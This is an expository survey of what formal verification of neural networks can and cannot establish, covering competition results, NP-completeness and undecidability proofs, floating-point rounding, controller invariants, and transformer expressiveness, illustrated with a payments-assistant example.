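Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works in much this way. It automatically adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and it runs on graphics processors. The method is fast when the bounds settle most units early. In the worst case, the bounds stay too loose until the solver has branched on nearly every unit, and each level of branching can double the number of cases.

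### NP-completeness

Katz, Barrett and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, like the satisfiability problem for logical formulas. The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that both halves of the proof had gaps. They had first published their repairs in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

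One half of the proof must show that every violation has evidence that is short and quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself, which can be checked by running the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that those numbers can be written in a reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of on and off units, which takes one bit per unit and can be checked quickly with linear programming. Their approach also shows that if any violating input exists, there is one with a short description.

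For the other half, we turn a logical formula into a network, so that a fast method for networks would also give a fast method for satisfiability. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x means "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) means "x or y or z", because it is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 when at least one is 1. If a formula requires many such conditions, they all hold exactly when their outputs add up to the number of conditions.

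The network can also receive inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, so Katz and colleagues added a test meant to accept only values within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. The test accepts x if ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) is between 0 and ε. But this accepts every value from 0 to 1. For example, if ε is 0.1 and x is 0.5, both terms are 0, so the test accepts x. Katz and colleagues corrected this part in a later version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange's correction uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

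Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units and a single output. It also remains NP-hard if the weights and constants can take only three values, one positive, one negative and zero. But for any fixed limit on the number of ReLU units, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the limit also bounds the number of patterns. Ten units, for example, have at most 1,024 patterns, however many inputs there are.

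NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases of a general problem, so to find out whether a particular network is hard to verify, we have to try. Some critics of AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend) nevertheless use NP-completeness as evidence that nobody can certify such systems. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that NP-completeness, not undecidability, is the relevant limit for language models that run with bounded text and finite precision. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) otherwise shares Agarwal's pessimism, but concedes that NP-completeness doesn't establish whether a particular network is hard to verify.

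### From collision avoidance to 138 million parameters

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu's designers had trained 45 neural networks to replace a large lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, with perhaps 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Reluplex proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. It could handle these larger networks because it let ReLU constraints fail temporarily while it searched for a solution, and branched on a unit only when it had to.

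These networks are now an easy test. Researchers have turned the original properties into 186 questions, each about one property of one network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

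The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was also the largest in the 2025 competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 test. Each property concerns small changes to one image, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

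A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Another test used traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters. The best tool found violations in 36 of the 45 questions, and no tool proved that any property held. Even networks trained to be easier to verify can be difficult. The designer of one test ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers of this kind, with 10,000 questions for each and up to 1,000 seconds per question. The tool failed to answer 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, including 14% of those for one network.

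Verifiers are programs too, and they can be faulty. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, in a test with violations deliberately hidden where standard searches would miss them. In most tests nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a false claim of proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties of some small vision transformers (relatives of the networks behind language models) hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and most questions with easily found violations had already been removed from this test. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether ACT was right about the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN could not prove. The organisers hope eventually to require each claim of proof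 to include a certificate, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program could check.

Correct proofs can still cover less than people want. One test in the competition concerns sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. For each sentence, the test uses the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contains a set of generated rewordings. The question is whether the network classifies every point in that box correctly. Two tools answered all 1,080 such questions and found violations in 662. But the proofs concern boxes of numbers, which only the language model connects to what people write. A violating point may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

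### Smooth activation functions

The method of checking patterns works because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Other activation functions are smooth curves. For example, the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises gradually from 0 to 1, and no finite set of straight pieces reproduces it exactly.

Whether we can still decide every question about such networks depends on a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski raised. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides any statement about the real numbers built only from addition, multiplication, comparison and logical terms such as "for all" and "there exists". Matiyasevich's negative result for whole numbers does not carry over to the real numbers, which have no gaps, making equations about them easier to analyse. Tarski then asked whether an algorithm could still exist if statements also used the exponential function, eˣ.

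*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proved that verifying networks that combine ReLU with the sigmoid and similar functions is decidable if and only if Tarski's extended theory is decidable. The paper described the decidability of that theory as an open problem. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown in the 1990s that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. The lack of a known algorithm for verifying these networks therefore does not show that the problem is undecidable.

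The difficulty is also limited to a boundary case. Suppose the inputs lie within fixed limits and we want to know whether the output of a sigmoid network can exceed 1. An algorithm can divide the range of inputs into smaller and smaller boxes and calculate bounds for each, which gives the greatest output to any desired precision. The algorithm will eventually prove that the limit holds if the greatest output is 0.98, or find a violation if it is 1.02. It may run forever only if the greatest output is exactly 1.

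We can avoid this case by accepting a small tolerance. *Verisig* (2018) points out that the problem becomes decidable if we loosen every constraint by a small fixed amount. An algorithm can then always determine either that no violation exists or that one exists under the looser constraints. The paper also proves that the exact problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their parameters. In engineering, the tolerance does little harm, because a system that comes within a millionth of its safety limit probably needs a redesign anyway.

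### Rounding

Computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and they round the result of each operation. A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic can therefore fail for the program that runs.

For example, we proved that the two-unit network satisfies f(x) ≤ 1 for every real x, but rounding can make it output 2. The common 32-bit format has too few digits to represent 16,777,217, so the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If x is 16,777,218, the second unit should output 16,777,217, but the standard rounding rule turns this into 16,777,216. The network subtracts this from 16,777,218 and outputs 2. In the standard 16-bit format, the same thing happens when x is only 2,050.

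For 32-bit inputs up to 16,777,216, the subtraction is exact whenever it matters and the limit of 1 holds. So the program's inputs must be restricted to guarantee that limit, although the proof about real numbers needed no such restriction. Larger networks perform millions of operations, and the result can also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Two computers can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same network and input.

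The competition's organisers have struggled with this problem. Their earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by a small margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The organisers' run also rounds its results, whereas many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on the software. At least one tool, PyRAT, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an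 ordinary processor.

Rounding makes the problem finite. A program with five 32-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, so its behaviour is decidable whatever activation function it uses, and Tarski's question no longer matters. Many deployed networks are also quantised, meaning they store their values as small whole numbers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and time. Five 8-bit inputs have about a trillion possible combinations, and a computer could try them all, but it couldn't try every image of 150,528 values, because the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

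A finite problem can even be harder in theory than the infinite one it replaces. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if specifications can refer to individual bits, which probably puts the problem outside NP. The extra difficulty arises when the number of bits can vary and is written as an ordinary numeral, because a few digits can then stand for an enormous number of bits. If the number of bits is fixed at 8, any violating input is short and quick to check, so the problem is in NP, and the result doesn't show that an 8-bit network is harder to verify than a real-valued one. In practice, quantised networks can still be hard for current tools to verify. The traffic-sign classifiers for which no tool proved anything were an extreme kind of quantised network, in which most weights are either 1 or −1.

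### Controllers that run without end

The fraud network and the image classifiers give one answer for each input. A network that controls a machine acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next input. We then want to know whether anything bad can happen, however long the machine runs.

Suppose the two-unit network controls the drain of a water tank. Once an hour, when the level is x metres, it lowers the level by f(x) metres. Rain adds d metres during the same hour, where d is between 0 and 1, so the next level is x − f(x) + d. We want to prove that the level never exceeds 2 metres.

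Checking a single hour is enough, starting from any level x between 0 and 2 metres. If x is at most 1, the network drains all the water and the next level is d, which is at most 1. If x is between 1 and 2, the network drains 1 metre and the next level is x − 1 + d, which is between 0 and 2. So a tank that starts the hour between 0 and 2 metres also ends it there, and the same is true of every later hour as long as the weather stays within the assumed limits.

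A set of states that the system can never leave, like the levels from 0 to 2 here, is called an invariant. Checking a proposed invariant is an ordinary verification problem for a ReLU network if linear inequalities describe both the set and the machine's behaviour. But if the arithmetic is exact and the numbers can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it ever reaches a given state. On whole numbers from 0 upward, the two-unit network tests for zero, because f(x) is 0 if x is 0 and 1 otherwise. With a few more units, a network can carry out one step of a two-counter machine, and it can simulate the whole machine if we feed its outputs back in as its next inputs. Every question about a single step is still decidable if the specification is linear.

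Researchers respond by training the invariant along with the controller. One test in the 2026 competition, called cersyve, combines a controller, a model of the machine and a second trained network that marks some states as safe. A tool has to check that no marked state breaks the safety constraints and that one step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. The test's questions cover the machine's whole range of states, unlike most in the competition. Three tools answered all 12 questions, and the property held in six. The networks were small, with at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

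In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published a more general method. It starts from a set of permitted actions already proved safe for unlimited time in a logic designed for physical systems. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses one of these actions. The proof about the physics therefore doesn't have to involve the network's weights.

These proofs hold for the model of the machine, which may differ from the machine. In another test from the competition, tools had to prove that a controller would bring a small drone back to a stable position. Two tools answered all 80 questions, and the property held in 68. But the test used a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion, to avoid their trigonometric functions, so the proofs are about this approximation. The water tank has a similar problem, because our model only records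 the level at the end of each hour. If the tank is at 2 metres and a metre of rain falls before the drain opens, the water will reach 3 metres, even though the proof is correct for the model.

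## Language models and inputs of unlimited length

The fraud network takes the same small number of inputs for every transfer. The payments assistant reads conversations that may be one sentence or a hundred pages long, and its language model applies the same parameters at any length. A fixed list of on-off patterns covers every input to a ReLU network of fixed input size, but no such list covers every input to the language model, because longer texts require more operations.

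Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually with a code for its position. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a score for each pair of positions, then gives each position a weighted average of the lists, with more weight on those with higher scores. Ordinary units such as ReLUs then process the result. In softmax attention, which real models use, every position gets some weight. Theorists often study hard attention instead, where only the highest-scoring positions count.

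Some transformers, known as encoders, read a text once and give one answer, such as "approve" or "refuse". Others generate text by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text, and reading the text again, so they can write down intermediate results and use them later. This gives them something like a tape, but some questions about encoders are undecidable too.

### Is there any text it accepts?

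Suppose the bank trains an encoder to read each conversation and approve or refuse the transfer. We want to prove that it never approves a transfer after the customer has revoked access. A violation would be a text that contains a revocation but that the encoder approves.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the simplest question of this kind, which is whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. They call this the satisfiability problem for transformers, by analogy with the one for logical formulas. Most verification tasks contain it. A general verifier should be able to check whether an encoder accepts nothing, which requires solving the satisfiability problem. If that problem is undecidable for some class of encoders, no general verifier for the class can be sound, complete and guaranteed to stop.

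If an encoder is satisfiable, we can confirm it by running the encoder on every text of one token, then every text of two tokens, and so on until it accepts one. But a proof of safety must show that the encoder accepts no text of any length. Where satisfiability is undecidable, no algorithm can confirm this in every case where it is true.

### Tiles in a triangle

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of encoders with hard attention and exact arithmetic. Their proof is a reduction from a tiling puzzle. Each puzzle consists of a finite set of tile types, rules for which types may be placed side by side and which one below the other, and a specified first and last tile. The task is to fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on, for as many rows as necessary. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution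 exists, because one row can represent a Turing machine's tape at one moment and the next row the same tape one step later, so a solution records a run that halts.

We can write a triangle of tiles as text, one row after another. For example, ABCDEF puts A in the first row, B and C in the second, and D, E and F in the third. The encoder has to check that each tile fits the next one in its row, which is the next token. It also has to check the tile below, which is r tokens later for a tile in row r. C is in the second row, so the tile below it is E, two tokens later.

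The first two layers of the encoder compute each token's row and column from its position. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth collects the results. The encoder accepts a text exactly when the text describes a solution, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide whether each puzzle has a solution.

The numbers in this construction must grow with the text because the encoder must distinguish position 1,000,000 from position 1,000,001. But the number of bits they need grows slowly. At a million tokens, the position takes 20 bits, and the sum of all positions so far, which the construction also uses, takes 39. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that satisfiability remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

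### Limiting the text or the arithmetic

Satisfiability is decidable for any encoder that a computer can run if we consider only texts of at most n tokens, because we can in principle try them all. How hard the problem is depends on how we write n. For the class in the tiling proof, it is NP-complete if we write n as a row of n strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete if we write n in ordinary digits. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proposed answer may take exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The task is the same in both cases, but the running time looks much worse when we compare it with the length of the numeral, since the number 1,000,000 has only seven digits and a text of that length takes at least a million steps to read.

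Satisfiability also becomes decidable if the encoder stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. With 16 bits there are only 65,536 different values, so the position codes must eventually repeat or stay at the same value. In attention, once enough copies of a token contribute to an average, rounding hides the effect of adding more. A long enough text therefore contains a stretch that we can cut out without changing the encoder's answer, as long as the later tokens keep the same position codes. By repeating such cuts, we can show that if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so an algorithm only has to check texts up to that length. The problem is still NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder may use any position code.

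The details of attention can make the problem harder still. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers unique-hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two such transformers agree on every text is also EXPSPACE-complete.

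In the construction by Bergsträßer and colleagues, a position can look back to the most recent earlier token of a particular kind. This allows the transformer to check that each binary number in a list, such as 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, is one more than the last. A transformer for 30-digit numbers needs to be only modestly larger, but the shortest text it accepts contains about a billion numbers. By stacking such lists in rows and comparing each entry with the one in the row before, they obtained transformers of size polynomial in N whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ tokens. For N = 10 this number has 309 digits, so anyone who tested such a transformer would find no text it accepts and would conclude that none exists.

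These hardness results hold even with fixed-width whole numbers, but they do not automatically apply to softmax attention. Unique-hard attention can reproduce anything fixed-width softmax attention does, so decidability results for unique-hard attention also apply to fixed-width softmax attention. It is still unknown whether softmax transformers can be equally compact.

### Multiplying by taking averages

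Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether satisfiability is also undecidable for softmax attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is, provided that precision can grow with the length of the text. The proof uses encoders with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. These encoders can only count how often each token occurs, but attention can multiply the counts, which is enough to make satisfiability undecidable.

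A text with three a's, four b's and an end marker has eight tokens. Suppose each a has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0. If attention gives every position the same weight, the average is 3/8. ReLU units can then keep the value 3/8 at each b and replace it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives (4 × 3/8) / 8, or 12/64, where 12 is the product of the two counts.

With steps like these, an encoder can test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation and accept the text only if they do. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be split into several equations that multiply at most two numbers at a time. The encoder accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide for every equation whether such a solution exists.

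Training can produce encoders that count in roughly this way. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained encoders to compare the number of b's in a text with a power of the number of a's, using texts of up to 500 tokens. Accuracy was at least 99% on new texts of the same lengths and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. The undecidability proof, however, requires encoders that are correct on every text, whatever its length.

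### Writing out intermediate steps

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that transformers can do this if they write out intermediate steps. Their transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. No token contains the whole tape, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is on the current square. It first averages all the movements so far, which gives the machine's position. It then finds the last step at which the machine was on that square and copies the symbol written there. Many later proofs reuse the paper's techniques, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized)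 Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

This construction uses hard attention and exact fractions whose denominators grow with every step, so no fixed number of bits can store them. *Big Bird* (2020) proved a similar result for a form of attention that needs less computation. It calls arbitrary precision an unrealistic but necessary assumption, because transformers would otherwise be finite-state.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) instead keeps the precision and the number of parameters fixed and lets the context window grow. The context window is the recent text that a model can read when it chooses the next token. When the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. To simulate a Turing machine, the window holds a copy of the machine's tape. The transformer reads the oldest symbol, writes it again at the end, with a change if the machine's rules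 require one, and repeats this until it has recopied the whole tape. One layer with a single attention operation is enough for this. The simulation is slow because one step of the machine can take as many tokens as the window holds.

Li and Wang also proved the converse. Up to a constant factor, a transformer with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with s squares of tape, so the window sets the amount of memory. Their proof still idealises attention as hard, and it changes the position code whenever the window grows so that the transformer can find the oldest token. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends Turing-completeness to softmax attention, with precision that grows with the length of the text.

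*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite result because it assumes that the position code never changes. It proves that a single transformer with such a code and fixed precision is not Turing-complete. The transformer cannot even do arithmetic on expressions of every length, because its position code eventually repeats and small attention weights round to zero.

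They also found a limit that applies at any precision. In a fixed softmax transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows. This limit affects the rule against paying after revocation, because a single token can determine whether the customer has revoked access. A two-state automaton applies the rule correctly to texts of every length. A fixed transformer cannot do so while always scoring the right answer above the alternatives by some fixed margin, because the effect of one token eventually becomes too small. The constant depends on the model, so the result does not show whether this happens in conversations of realistic length.

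These proofs construct suitable parameters by hand. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but notes that training may not produce such a transformer. It also lists the bounded context windows of real models as a limitation of all such proofs.

### A fixed context window

A deployed model has a fixed context window and finite precision. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model that reads only strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton. Its state is the text in the window, and there are only finitely many possible texts. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the model on its own will ever output a given sentence, even if it keeps generating text forever. If the model picks tokens at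 random, we can treat the random choices as extra inputs and ask what it could output. Strictly speaking, the undecidability results do not apply to such a model.

This objection is correct, but it doesn't help much if you want to verify the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens (about 750 English words). Nobody can try them all, and methods that cover many inputs at once have made much less progress on language models than on smaller networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still largely out of reach of verification tools, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that there has been little research on verifying them. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange reviewed methods for verifying safety properties of transformers, and all of those methods were incomplete.

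The undecidability results also mean that no algorithm can determine in every case whether an idealised transformer, with no limit on text or precision, is safe. Such an algorithm would have been useful because a proof that the idealised transformer is safe might cover whatever window and hardware a developer later chose.

### Memory and tools

Developers often connect a model to storage outside its context window. An assistant may save notes to a file, search old messages or run other programs. Schuurmans connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and showed that the combination can exactly simulate a universal Turing machine. The simulation used a particular set of prompts and required no change to the model's parameters.

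In the earlier construction, software outside the model did part of the computation by parsing the model's output. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini acknowledge this weakness in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) and show that a language model can simulate a universal machine without such help if it can write intermediate steps without limit.

In both cases the model stays the same and only the starting text varies. If storage is unlimited, no algorithm can determine, for every starting text, whether the system will ever output a particular word. So a question about a single model can be undecidable if it covers all the texts the model might start from. Harrison and colleagues' result about access rights has the same form, with a fixed set of commands and a varying starting matrix.

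Qiao and colleagues proved that an agent design closer to the ones developers use is Turing-complete. One transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and simple tools copy text into and out of memory. Both transformers have finite precision. The researchers also tested this design with real models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, and it raised the accuracy of one model, GLM4.5-air, from 73% to 83%. The transformers in the proof never make a mistake, but the GLM4.5-air agent still got 216 expressions wrong. The theorem covers what such a system could compute with suitable parameters, not how reliably an existing one does it.

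Cui, Wei and He argue in *Position* (2026) that the Turing-completeness of language models relies heavily on context management, which includes how the surrounding software chooses what the model reads next. An analyst therefore has to examine that software as well as the model. Real storage is finite, so the whole system is still finite-state. But its limit is now the size of a disk or a cloud account, which the owner can increase at any time without changing the model.

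### How long must a test be?

Developers usually test a model on texts up to some length and hope that the results hold for longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier theorem about when a sufficient test length can be calculated. For a given class of systems, an algorithm can calculate this length if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two systems in the class agree on every input.

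If we can calculate a length sufficient to reveal any difference between two systems, we can decide whether they agree by running both on every text up to that length. Conversely, if we can decide whether two systems agree, we can calculate a sufficient length. Only finitely many systems have descriptions below a given size, so we can list all the pairs that disagree and search for the shortest text that separates each pair. The length of the longest of these texts is sufficient for all systems below that size.

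Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for transformers with as few as two layers if the precision inside attention can grow with the text. A sufficient length exists for each size of transformer, but these lengths grow faster than any computable function. For transformers with fixed precision, a length exponential in the transformer's size is enough, and some transformers require an exponential length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues that fixed precision is the more useful case to study, because experiments show that trained transformers handle longer texts well on the tasks the paper covers. An exponential bound is still useless for testing a model with billions of parameters.

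### Extracting a controller that can be proved correct

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) proved a similar limit for small controllers with unlimited external memory. The memory is an unlimited grid of squares, and at each step a controller reads the symbol on its square, writes a symbol and moves. No algorithm can take the descriptions of any two controllers and return a length such that, if they act identically on all inputs up to that length, they act identically on all inputs. The researchers avoided this limit for particular controllers by proving them correct.

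Suppose one controller runs the earlier step-counting program for a Turing machine M, and another runs the same program but always writes 0. The two controllers differ on some input exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that returned a sufficient test length would solve the halting problem.

Papazov and colleagues trained controllers that were small recurrent networks, which update a short list of numbers at each step. They did not use transformers, which have more difficulty keeping track of a state. The networks learned from records of what a hand-written expert program read, wrote and did, but not of its internal states. The tasks were addition and multiplication, each in binary and decimal, and simulating any Turing machine from a description on the grid.

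| Task | Training inputs | Longest successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Up to 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Simulating Turing machines | 5 machines, up to 5 symbols | 10 machines, 500 symbols |

For binary addition, 25 examples were enough. The researchers set the limits on test length shown in the table, and the best networks did not fail at those lengths. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up only of nines takes about 50 million steps, and successful networks got every step right. Five of the ten simulated machines were new to the networks.

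Such tests do not prove that a network is correct for every length. The researchers built a faulty controller for binary addition that copies the expert perfectly on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. In principle, a similar fault could first appear at 5,001 digits.

To rule this out, they extracted finite controllers from the trained networks in two ways. In the first, they recorded a network's internal numbers over many runs and grouped similar ones into a single state. If a state and a symbol then led to two incompatible results, they started again with finer groups. In the second, they used networks that assign a probability to each possible next state. They trained these networks further to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and kept only the most likely next state in the extracted controller.

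A proof can then compare the extracted controller with the expert by matching up their states and showing that, from every matching pair that can occur, both take the same action and reach another matching pair. Like the invariant for the water tank, this proof covers runs of any length. Papazov and colleagues provide eight such proofs, which together cover all the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated the proofs, and the researchers verified the arguments. Separate programs check the finite lists of transitions that the proofs depend on.

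The proofs apply to the extracted controllers, and extending the proofs to the original networks requires further assumptions. For the grouping method, we must assume that no future run would change the extracted set of states and transitions. In one test the set stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

The probability method requires the network's internal numbers to stay within a distance ε of the intended state at every step of every run. It also requires the score of the right action to exceed every other score by a margin of more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. For example, if the margin is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and ρ is 0.0001, the errors are far too small to change the action. The researchers supported the bound on ε with measurements but did not prove it for runs of unlimited length. Anyone who needs a guarantee can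 avoid both sets of assumptions by running the extracted controller instead of the network.

This approach requires a correct algorithm to compare with, and it helps that the algorithms here are small. The expert for binary addition has 11 states, and the one that can simulate any Turing machine has only 15. An analyst might use the same approach to verify a small network that tracks daily totals or revocation, because the rules for these are explicit. But nobody has a correct algorithm for interpreting "pay my sister back", so that part of the assistant could not be verified this way, even if someone could extract a manageable controller from it.

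## What finite evidence and a time limit can establish

Suppose the payments assistant writes a small program that pays the customer's rent on the first of every month. The bank has to decide whether to run it using only the program's text and the bank's own requirements, with no correct algorithm to compare it with. Pérez-Acle analyses this situation for programs in a language that can express any computation. No checker can give the right verdict on all of them, but for some requirements a checker can still confirm one of the two answers, either that a program meets the requirement or that it doesn't. Setting a time limit or narrowing the set of programs allows a checker to decide more.

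### Three requirements on a program

The first requirement is that a program never performs a forbidden act, such as paying somebody who isn't on the approved list. A checker can confirm a violation using only the number of the step at which the payment occurs.

No algorithm can confirm compliance for every compliant program. The proof of Rice's theorem uses a program that simulates a machine M on an input w and pays a stranger only if the simulation halts. This program complies exactly when M runs forever on w, so an algorithm that confirmed every compliant program could also confirm every case of a machine running forever, which is impossible.

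Pérez-Acle tested the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. In a million steps, it examined every even number up to 2,000,004 and did nothing forbidden. A similar program for the false claim that every square is below one million also did nothing forbidden through step 1,000, but took the forbidden action at step 1,001.

Only a proof could show that the Goldbach program is safe. Goldbach's conjecture is still open, but mathematicians do sometimes find such proofs. A weaker version of the conjecture replaces the two primes with any two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 8 qualifies because it is 2 × 2 × 2. GPT-6 Astra proved this version for every even number above 2, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. A program that pays a stranger if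 it finds a counterexample to the weaker version is therefore safe. The same is true of a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of primes. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that users of the proof-checking language Lean have verified the proof of that hypothesis.

The second requirement is confidentiality. Suppose the program publishes a monthly summary to a shared household account, and the summary must not reveal whether the customer also has a private account. Let the secret be 1 if there is a private account and 0 otherwise. The program complies if it publishes the same complete sequence of values in both cases. In Pérez-Acle's model, the observer ignores timing and can't tell a stopped program from a slow one.

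Two small programs show that neither compliance nor violation is confirmable here. The first simulates M on w and publishes the secret only if the simulation halts, so it complies exactly when M runs forever. Confirming every case of compliance would therefore mean confirming every case of running forever, which no procedure can do. The second program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it simulates M on w first and publishes a 0 only if the simulation halts. It leaks the secret exactly when M runs forever, because the summary then contains a 0 for one secret and stays empty for the other. Confirming every leak would also mean confirming every case of running forever.

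The third requirement is that the program eventually answers every request, and again neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. For compliance, the requests can be numbered and the earlier step-counting program adapted so that, on request n, it loops forever if M halts within n steps and answers otherwise. It then answers every request exactly when M never halts. For violation, a program can ignore the content of each request, simulate M, and answer only if M halts. This program violates the requirement exactly when M runs forever.

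### What a finite record can settle

These results follow a general pattern, described by the Rice–Shapiro theorem. If a property of the functions that programs compute is confirmable, then a function has that property exactly when some finite part of it, a table of inputs and outputs, already does. In general, the only way to learn what an arbitrary program does is to run it, and anyone running it can see only finitely many results in a finite time.

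Pérez-Acle extended this to visible acts such as payments and publications. A record here gives a finite sequence of events for each of finitely many inputs. A program matches a record if, on each of those inputs, its behaviour begins with those events. A property that depends only on visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list a set of records such that a program has the property if and only if it matches at least one of them.

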